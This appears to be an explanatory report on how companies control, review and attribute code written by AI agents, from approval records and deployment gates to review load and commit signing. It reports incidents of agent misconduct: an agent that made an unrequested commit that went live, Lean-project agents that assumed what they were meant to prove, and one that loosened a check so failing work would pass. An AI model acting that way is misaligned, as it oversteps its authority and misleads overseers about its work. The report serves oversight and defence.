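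In a post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub estimates that Copilot's reviewer finds 57% to 67% of real problems, depending on the price tier. The estimate uses problems that people or other agents also identified, so it leaves out those that everyone missed. Copilot's review may be good enough for a spelling correction in the documentation, but a person should still review the rounding rule.

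### What 271,035 past decisions show

To see how much work people might save by reusing earlier decisions and applying rules, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed public records of 271,035 past decisions. The decisions were about agents' pull requests on GitHub, machine translations that people corrected before publishing them on Wikipedia, and suggestions from a writing assistant. The researchers went through them in order, using timestamps where available, and checked whether an earlier decision or a rule could have replaced the person each time. They then compared the result with the person's actual decision.

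| | Code review | Translation | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided by reuse alone | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Avoided reviews where the person had decided differently, with reuse and rules | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

Reuse would hardly help with code, since fewer than one pull request in a hundred matched an earlier one. Most of the skipped code reviews would have come from the documentation rule. Together, reuse and the documentation rule would have skipped about 2,800 reviews, and the outcome would have differed from the person's decision in roughly 30 of them. This looks promising, but it measures agreement with past reviewers, who may have approved bad changes.

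The translation rule did much worse. It skipped review for short passages from low-risk subjects if the vocabulary and structure passed automatic checks. People had decided differently in about 63% of the additional cases it skipped. A keyword search through the disagreements found clumsy wording, phrases in the wrong order and poor choices of terms, none of which the checks could detect. The search left 86% of the disagreements unexplained, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

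The writing suggestions had no rule, so all the disagreement came from reusing earlier decisions. The system compared the preceding text and the prompt, but apparently not the suggestion itself. If so, it could apply a decision about one suggestion to a different one, which is the kind of match the researchers warn against.

In a separate fault-injection test, the researchers ran the plan validator on 999 artificial plans. Some lacked an approval, had the wrong kind, or had one that covered only some of the routes to the final action. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is a useful test of the algorithm, but the same people wrote the plans and the validator, and no agent tried to obtain the token or get around the adapter.

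The replay also reproduced the stored digest in all 252,386 cases where the public data included the final text or code, which shows that the system can recover what it stored. None of the public records contain proof of the reviewer's credentials, so the replay couldn't test whether reviewers were still authorised. The researchers tested that check with made-up credentials instead.

This makes the design look feasible, but it doesn't show that guarded commits stop more bad merges than GitHub's existing controls, because the researchers didn't compare them with any approval system in use. They suggest running both on the same work and measuring, among other things, how long it takes to trace a reverted change back to its cause with each.

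## How does an accepted change reach deployment, and who authorises that step?

Alice's approval record for the rounding fix covers only a merge into main. In the billing repository that merge also starts a deployment, so customers get the new rule without anyone separately deciding to release it. This can happen even if the merge meets all four conditions for a guarded commit.

Hosting services often deploy merged changes to production by default. Vercel creates a production deployment each time someone merges into or pushes to the production branch, normally main, and Netlify typically does the same after a push to that branch. By default, Vercel also deploys all other branches to preview addresses, so code that a developer pushes for review can start running before anyone has read it.

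Vercel deploys a commit from an organisation's private repository only if the commit's author has access to the Vercel project. This membership check doesn't show that anyone decided to release that version. An agent that commits under its user's name would presumably pass it.

One decision can reasonably cover both merging and releasing a change if the reviewer knows that merging releases it. A single decision causes trouble when Alice approves the code on Friday evening and assumes that someone will release it on Monday.

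### An unrequested commit that went live

In *Agentic Worktree feature is Dangerous*, a Cursor forum user blames the product's new worktree feature for downtime on a live service. The user says an agent was merging a worktree into the main repository, where a developer was working, when it "randomly decided to create a commit" that deployed "extremely unfinished work". Cursor had previously merged worktrees with a fixed procedure, which the user considered safe, but now left the merge to the agent.

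This is one user's account, and it omits how the commit was pushed. Either the agent pushed it too, or a later push included it.

The user rejected in advance the suggestion that developers should work on branches. People at the company constantly commit straight to main because it is much faster, and main deploys automatically. The user argued that many individuals and fast-moving teams already work this way and that more will.

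Someone signing as "Dean", apparently from Cursor's staff, replied that the incident was "genuinely serious". Dean acknowledged that other users had reported unpredictable behaviour in worktrees and said the team was reworking the feature. As a stopgap, Dean suggested telling the agent, either directly or in the project's rules, not to commit without confirmation, but admitted that this was "not perfect".

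Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a newer design in which the user reviews the agent's finished work and can then commit it, open a pull request or bring the changes into the main workspace. This restores the user's decision before the merge. But the same page suggests asking the agent to commit and push, so a company that deploys from main still needs a control outside the agent.

The user has fair reasons for working on main, but doing so makes every push to main a release. The company could keep its pace while letting agents commit only in their own worktrees and denying them the credential to push to main. It could also require a person to approve each deployment.

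### A second approval, for the deployment

GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains how to add that wait. An environment is a named target, such as production, with its own rules and secrets. A project can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and a job that uses the environment can't start until one of them approves it.

The job can't read the environment's secrets before then either. The company should therefore store the deployment credential only in the environment, so that a workflow that leaves out the environment can't deploy.

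By default, the person who started a deployment can also approve it, and administrators can bypass the rules. A project can turn off both permissions. Price may be an obstacle, because GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans offer required reviewers only for public repositories. A private billing repository would need the Enterprise plan.

Suppose Alice merges C on Monday and the deployment job waits. On Tuesday, an operations engineer clicks "Approve and deploy", the button described in GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. If the workflow checks out C by its ID, the engineer releases the version Alice approved. If it checks out `main` by name, the engineer releases whatever `main` contains on Tuesday, which may include a colleague's later change.

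### When the approved file leads to other files

Workflow files are often short and leave the details to other files, so a precise record of the workflow can still miss most of what a deployment does. Hossen gives the example of Terraform, which creates cloud resources from text files that describe them.

```
.github/workflows/deploy.yml       runs "terraform apply"
terraform/main.tf                  loads the iam module
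terraform/modules/iam/main.tf      sets the deployed role's permissions
```

An engineer approves `deploy.yml`, and the approval record stores its path and SHA-256 digest. Before the run starts, someone edits another file to let the deployed role, the identity under which the program runs, write to a storage bucket. The gate hashes `deploy.yml`, finds the expected digest and lets the run start. The program gets a permission that the engineer never approved, although the record is genuine and the approved file hasn't changed.

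Hossen calls the repository files that a run's configuration tells it to read the authority set. Let R be the state of the repository, t the task, A(R, t) its authority set, and S the set of files that the approval covers. Then the approval is

```
sound  if  S ⊇ A(R, t)
exact  if  S = A(R, t)
```

An approval is sound if it covers every file in the authority set, and exact if it covers nothing else, so that unrelated edits don't cancel it. Authority-set integrity, the property Hossen proposes, requires the approval to be sound.

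The gate sorts the files by path, computes a digest for each, and hashes the list of paths and digests. It repeats the calculation before the run and stops if the result differs. Terraform loads every configuration file in a module's directory, so the record also has to cover the names in that directory. Otherwise someone could add a file without changing any recorded digest.

| What the approval covers | After an edit to the `iam` module | After an edit to the README |
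|---|---|---|
| `deploy.yml` | Still accepted, wrongly | Still accepted |
| The authority set | Rejected | Still accepted |
| The whole commit | Rejected | Rejected |

For a single release, it is simplest to approve the whole commit. Alice's record names C, so it also covers the Terraform files, provided the deployment runs C. Approving each commit as a whole doesn't suit a standing approval, such as permission for an agent to run `terraform apply` whenever a task needs it, because the permission would end at the next commit.

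To see how often the problem arises, Hossen searched GitHub for workflows, policies and similar files that depend on other files, and audited the dependencies of 30 of them. Listing these dependencies correctly was hard even for people. The audit changed 12 of the initial lists and excluded 10 cases, leaving 20 repositories with authority sets of 2 to 44 files.

Hossen then checked up to 500 commits from each repository, 5,251 in total. Of these, 542 changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. A check on the approved file alone would have missed all 296. Checking the full set would have required a new approval for about one commit in ten.

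These were ordinary development commits, not attacks. The 54.6% doesn't apply to GitHub as a whole, because Hossen looked for files that depend on others. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

Hossen made edits of this kind in local copies of two of these repositories. One edit gave a deployed role write access to a bucket it could previously only read, and the other reduced the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, but a check on the authority set rejected them.

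An agent can list the files, since it has already read the repository, but it may leave some out. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do this in four projects, and 59 of 62 usable records covered every audited file available to the agent. However, 16 runs on one Terraform project produced five different sets of files, and two of Claude Code's records left out all 42 Terraform files. Both records had correct digests, so a gate that checked only the digest would have accepted them.

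Hossen therefore recommends taking the list from a source the gate can verify, such as a reviewed manifest or Terraform itself. Terraform can save a plan that contains the configuration and the operations it will perform. The operations engineer could read that plan and approve its digest, and the workflow could then apply the saved plan instead of making a new one.

The check covers only files in the repository. It leaves out the job's machine image, package registries, third-party workflow steps, secrets, and the current state of the cloud. If someone changes the secret that holds the billing database's address, an unchanged C can deploy against the wrong database.

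### Approving the plan, the test release and production separately

A company can also split the decision into stages, so that permission for one never counts as permission for the next. In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at their employer, MewDesign, which makes a commercial AI design product.

The system has five automated workers, called loops. One plans, one writes code in an isolated worktree, one reviews, one releases to a test environment, and one updates the records after a production release. Each loop reads the current state from GitHub when it starts and writes its result back there, instead of passing work to the others in conversation.

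| Stage | What a person approves | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | One version of the plan | Write and test the code |
| Test | One exact commit | Merge it into the test branch and deploy it to the test environment |
| Production | The merge and the release, which people control | Update the records afterwards |

As with a guarded commit, Alice's approval of C doesn't carry over to a later commit. Each approval also works only once.

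The release worker also has to check that the deployment happened. At MewDesign, a deployment service once accepted a request before the running program had changed, so a successful reply no longer counts as proof. The worker has to confirm which version is running, that it is healthy, that its recent logs show no serious errors, and that a test of something users can see passes.

The evidence comes from a snapshot, taken on 23 July 2026, of 50 records created over less than three days on 26 issues and pull requests. For five pull requests, the system locked one exact commit for a test release. Three of these went on to the test environment, with evidence that the right version was running, and two stopped before the merge.

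One of the three took 8 hours and 59 minutes from plan to verified test release, including time spent waiting for people. The first approval of the plan contained extra words, so the system rejected it and waited about two hours for the exact phrase. After the test release, a review led to a new commit. The system cancelled the old approval and evidence, and the reviewing worker stopped because the available test results were for an earlier version of the code.

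This shows that the process can work and that it stopped correctly at least once. Pang and colleagues didn't compare it with another process, so we can't tell from this whether it is safer or faster. The records are confidential, and the system's main designer analysed them. All three releases went to a test environment, so they are weak evidence of how agents would handle production.

Some of the limits are also only written instructions that the tools don't enforce. A more awkward weakness is that the automation posts through a person's GitHub account. People give approval by commenting, but the account name on a comment can't reliably show whether a person or an agent wrote it. Giving the agents their own account, and leaving it off the list of approvers, would make the approvals more convincing.

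Pang and colleagues would give agents more authority only with stronger checks and enough evidence to justify the added risk. They set no threshold, but they propose measuring how often agents exceed their authority, whether the system rejects outdated evidence, and whether an interrupted run recovers without deploying twice. They also suggest introducing faults, such as delayed test results or repeated requests. Until MewDesign has run such tests, it has little basis for letting agents release to production.

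Agents also have no independent authority over database migrations, changes to production data, or payment or permission logic. The rounding fix might well count as payment logic. It makes sense to restrict migrations and changes to production data because mistakes there are especially hard to reverse.

### What a revert leaves behind

If the new rounding rule is wrong, the company can usually restore the old program quickly. Vercel's *Rolling back a production deployment* describes a command that takes seconds to send visitors back to an earlier build, without rebuilding it. After a rollback, new pushes to main don't go live until someone promotes a deployment, according to Vercel's *Performing an Instant Rollback on a Deployment*. This keeps another merge from bringing the fault back, but a developer who merges a corrected rule may wrongly assume it is live.

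Rolling back a program doesn't roll back its database. Suppose the agent's change included a migration (a script that alters the database's structure) that dropped a column of unrounded totals. The deployment runs the migration and then starts the new program. When the developer reverts the commit, the old program returns and tries to read a column that no longer exists.

Undoing a migration takes another migration, as Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery* explains for its own database tool. If the original migration dropped a column, the new one can add the column back but can't restore its values. Anyone who wants to keep those values has to copy them elsewhere before dropping the column.

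Prisma prompts for confirmation when someone plans a migration that deletes data, but not when the migration runs. Whoever writes the migration, whether a person or an agent, can also confirm in advance with a command option. In a repository that deploys on every merge, an agent could therefore confirm the deletion itself, and review would be the last chance for a person to notice it. When a migration deletes a column, it is safer to first release a version of the program that no longer uses the column, and delete the column later under a separate approval. Until the column is deleted, the company can still go back to the old version.

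Git can't restore a deleted volume either. It may hold the Terraform file that describes the volume, but not the data. If a merge removes that description and the deployment deletes the volume, reverting the merge makes Terraform create a new, empty one.

Only a backup can bring the data back. *Implementing a roll back strategy*, from the database tool maker Redgate, warns that scripts for undoing migrations can't replace one. Redgate also advises testing the restore procedure, and recommends storage snapshots because they can be much faster than ordinary backups for large databases. Snapshots can disappear with the volume, as PocketOS's backups did, so at least one copy should be in a separate account that the agent and the deployment job can't access.

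Separate credentials limit how much one mistake can destroy. For the billing service, the company could divide them like this.

| Credential | Who can use it | What it must not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Push to the agent's branch | The agent or its gate | Changes to main |
| Deploy the program | The deployment job, after approval | Deleting volumes or backups |
| Change the database's structure | The migration job, after its own approval | Deleting backups |
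| Add a backup | The backup job | Deleting or overwriting older backups |
| Delete a backup | An administrator | Use by any agent or deployment job |

With this division, the agent can't start a production deployment by pushing to its own branch, and a faulty migration can't delete the backups. The migration can still delete live data, so the company also needs to decide how much data loss it can accept. If it backs up the database every night and a migration destroys a table at four in the afternoon, that day's invoices are lost unless another system has a copy.

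## Does a human commit mean that a human checked the change?

A human commit doesn't by itself mean that a human checked the change. A person's name on a commit shows only that someone, or some program, created it with that name in Git's settings. Even a person who really approved the change may not have read it. Reading matters because a mistake such as a wrong rounding rule can pass every test, and then only a careful reader will catch it.

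### What a commit's fields establish

Git might print the commit for the rounding fix like this, leaving out the dates.

```
commit C
Author:  Alice <alice@billing.example>
Commit:  Alice <alice@billing.example>

    Fix rounding of invoice totals

    Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
    Signed-off-by: Alice <alice@billing.example>
```

The author is supposed to be whoever wrote the change, and the committer whoever created this commit. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that someone else sent. Git takes both names from its settings and doesn't check them. The last two lines, called trailers, are ordinary text in the commit message, so whoever writes the message can add, change or omit them.

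A commit can also carry a signature, which covers the files, the parent commits, the author and committer names, and the message. As with a signed test record, a valid signature ties this exact version to a key, but it doesn't show whether the names are true or whether a person or an agent used the key.

### 2,778 commits and no human code

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used agents to write a machine-checked proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory. The result is 126,367 lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check mathematical proofs. Language-model sessions generated all of it, but the names on the commits give the impression that people wrote at least some of it.

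| How the commit names its author | Commits |
|---|---|
| An account named after an agent | 464 |
| A person's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 |
| A person's account, with no mention of an agent | 1,990 |
| Total | 2,778 |

Only 788 commits, or 28%, show any sign of an agent. Early in the project, agents ran on the developers' own computers and used whatever Git identity they found there. The team later set up separate agent accounts and co-author trailers. Agents also posted 782 replies to review comments under developers' accounts, so the review discussions don't reliably show who took part either.

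People checked this work, though the names on the commits don't show it. One of the mathematicians behind the original proof compared the final theorem statements and the corrections with the published paper. The team also reviewed the definitions those statements depend on.

Setting up the agent accounts from the start would have avoided most of the confusion in this project. But *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found other weaknesses in agent markers. The researchers searched for markers in commits cited by GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities. In 448 advisories, at least one cited commit directly credited an agent, and in 447 of those the credit was in the commit message.

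That text can disappear when a branch is merged, because many projects squash the branch's commits into one, and the new message may leave out the trailers. A person named in the text can also be mistaken for an agent. Segal and colleagues had to discard 29 advisories because the supposed coding agent, Devin, was actually one of two human contributors with that name.

Even an accurate marker doesn't show how much the agent wrote or whether a person rewrote that work afterwards. A missing marker is less informative still, as the 1,990 commits in the Lean project show.

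### A signing key that only agents use

*Sandboxing coding agents* (Lee, 2026) explains how to give agents their own signing key. Lee creates an SSH key for them and registers it with GitHub for signing only. If he also registered it for logging in, an agent could use it to reach every repository that his account can reach. A separate key-holding program lets the sandbox use only this key. Lee keeps his own key on a YubiKey, a small hardware device.

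He also sets the author name in the sandbox to "Micah Lee (agent)" and gives each sandbox a GitHub token limited to the repositories it needs. In his test, the agent made a signed commit and opened a pull request in 30 seconds.

GitHub marked that commit "Verified" because the key belongs to Lee's account. The badge therefore doesn't mean a person made the commit. Readers have to click on it to see which key was used. The author's name is clear in `git log`, but Lee notes that it isn't easy to see on GitHub's pages.

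An agent can change the author name inside its sandbox, but it can't sign with a key it has no access to. The billing company should therefore rely more on the human key than on the agent's, and count a decision as Alice's only if it is signed with her key. She can sign the approval record, but she shouldn't add her signature to C. A signature is part of the commit, so adding one would produce a new commit whose ID wouldn't appear in the test record or the approval.

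If a developer's signing key is on a device that requires a touch for each signature, it is much harder for an agent on her computer to sign a commit in her name. But she can still touch the device without having read the diff.

### Who answers for the patch?

Linux kernel developers use commit trailers to record who is responsible for a change. A `Signed-off-by` line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. According to the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, agents must not add this line, because only humans can legally certify it. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the change.

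The rules on disclosing AI use have changed more. In May 2026, the Linux kernel's *coding assistants* file specified an `Assisted-by` line with the agent's name and model version. In September, the version in one kernel source tree specified only `Assisted-by: LLM`, plus any specialised analysis tools. In early November, the page on the kernel's documentation site didn't mention the line. Kernel developers maintain several source trees, which can differ, so they may not have dropped it.

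According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's policy on AI code grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting, where human accountability was "non-negotiable". Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to write one but didn't commit to enforcing it.

The sign-off clearly shows who is responsible for a patch, but it is poor evidence that anyone inspected the patch. The kernel's rules require a review, but the certificate concerns the code's origin, and Git can add the sign-off line automatically. If Alice signs off on a patch without opening it, she is as responsible for it as if she had spent an hour reviewing it, and the sign-off looks the same.

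Making someone responsible for a change gives them a reason to be careful but no extra time. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,118 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer, describes how developers remain accountable for whatever they ship, while reviewers receive more contributions than they can handle, from authors who may not fully understand the code they submit.

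Some projects require a second person to check each change. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for simulation software that follows nuclear-industry quality standards. Each change must have a human author, who is fully accountable for it, and an independent human reviewer must verify it. Agents may criticise the change beforehand but cannot replace the reviewer. Each commit must also record how far AI was involved, and the repository keeps a readable log of the exchanges with the AI.

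### What happened to review when output doubled

Requiring a reviewer doesn't ensure a thorough review, and reviews are likely to be less thorough as the number of changes grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

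Because the developers began using AI tools in different months, He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output after starting with the change for co-workers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI use had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and two stricter methods gave smaller, statistically weak results. The total increase and what happened to review are not in doubt.

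| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

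The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, while the total number of pull requests grew threefold. If both increases are measured from roughly the same starting point, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

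He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, which suggests reviewers weren't simply approving them without checking. Review seems to have declined for all code at the same time, though by the end about 90% of pull requests were AI-authored, which left few others to compare.

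### Why steady revert rates don't settle the matter

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and the share that got merged fell only from 91% to 85%. If less review had let through many more bad changes, reverts might have become more common. He et al. reasonably take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers also merge most changes. Reverts are more informative, but they include only the faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. If the new rounding rule is wrong, a customer may complain three months later, and a colleague will probably correct the line instead of reverting the original change, so the correction is counted as a bug fix.

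Bug fixes grew faster than other work. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in that repository than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the check would miss fixes made by a colleague or after the two weeks.

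### Is the decline the same everywhere?

This company had a public target and no spending limit on AI tools, so it had strong reasons to move fast. The evidence from public repositories is more mixed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that rate held steady from early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower.

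Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people cause it. The rate fell below 30% among those the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less review in its open-source sample, where most pull requests that a person and an AI made together closed without explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is worrying because these contributors are less likely to know what a change might break.

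### Does mandatory review become a formality?

Practitioners disagree about what to do. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects posts with titles such as "AI Code Review Is the New Bottleneck" and "AI Didn't Kill Code Review – You Did". Some argue that mandatory review becomes a formality at this volume, so a company gains little by requiring it. Others argue that review stays useful if changes are smaller, the evidence is better and people face fewer prompts.

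The figures from He and colleagues partly support the pessimists. When the review load doubled, almost all the extra reviews were approvals without comment, and requiring a human review of every change would probably have produced more of them. But about half of all pull requests already got a silent approval before AI tools spread, and a reviewer may read a correct change carefully and have nothing to add. The typical reviewer also commented on as many changes as before. The company's reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention to spread over much more code. That is a reason to choose what they review, but it doesn't show that their reviews were worthless.

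We can't tell from the study whether smaller pull requests would have helped, because the company's pull requests grew. Smaller ones are surely easier to understand and to reject. But AI use was also associated with more than twice as many changed lines per developer, and splitting those lines into smaller pull requests doesn't reduce the amount someone has to read.

Better evidence can reduce how much a person has to check, and the Lean project is the clearest example. Lean checked 126,367 lines of proof, so nobody had to check them by hand. The expert could concentrate on whether the theorem statements and definitions meant what they should.

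The automated evidence still misled the team for a while. On 29 April, the code contained only one explicit placeholder for a missing proof, but 114 of the 283 statements the team was tracking were not fully formalised. In some cases, agents had assumed what they were supposed to prove. In a separate session, an agent loosened a check so that its failing work would pass. An audit found the change 14 minutes later, and the loosened check never reached the main branch.

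Adding more automated reviewers doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on what they find. Lu and colleagues had a model classify 21,651 review comments and reports, most of them from bots. It identified 3,953 claims of a defect or a risk, but found a repair in the same discussion for only 18% of them. Other repairs may have come later or elsewhere, so the remaining claims weren't necessarily ignored. Still, a long review thread is weak evidence that someone dealt with the problems in it.

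Alice should therefore spend her time on the assumptions behind the automated checks. For the rounding fix, she would first compare the expected totals in the tests with the customer contracts, and then read the few changed lines in `invoice.py`. The kernel's rules help reviewers in a similar way. An agent that reports a non-trivial bug must try to build a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug. It must also test its fix and state plainly anything it couldn't test.

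**Fewer prompts** should help too, since Anthropic's users approved nearly every request and some people turn the requests off. But the earlier tests of sandboxes and staged changes counted interruptions and didn't measure whether people judged the remaining requests better. This part of the optimists' case is therefore plausible but unproven.

A company can also let changes wait until someone has time to review them, but the wait can be long. Segal and colleagues found that the median delay in GitHub's reviews of security advisories from repositories' own maintainers rose from 0.4 days for those published in January 2026 to 41.4 days for those published in September. They can't prove the cause, but GitHub has reported a sharp rise in submissions. That is a long wait for a security notice, but a backlog is easier to notice than a rushed approval, which looks the same as a careful one.

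A reasonable compromise for the billing repository is to require careful human review of any change that affects amounts of money, and to limit how many agent-written changes can wait for one reviewer at a time. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go without human review, and to track which code people no longer read.

The company should also test its reviewers, because neither approval rates nor revert rates show how many faults they miss. It could borrow from mutation testing by occasionally putting a known fault into a change awaiting review and blocking that change from merging. If the fault rounds invoices to the nearest ten cents and Alice approves the change, the company learns that her review missed it, which it couldn't learn from her signature alone.
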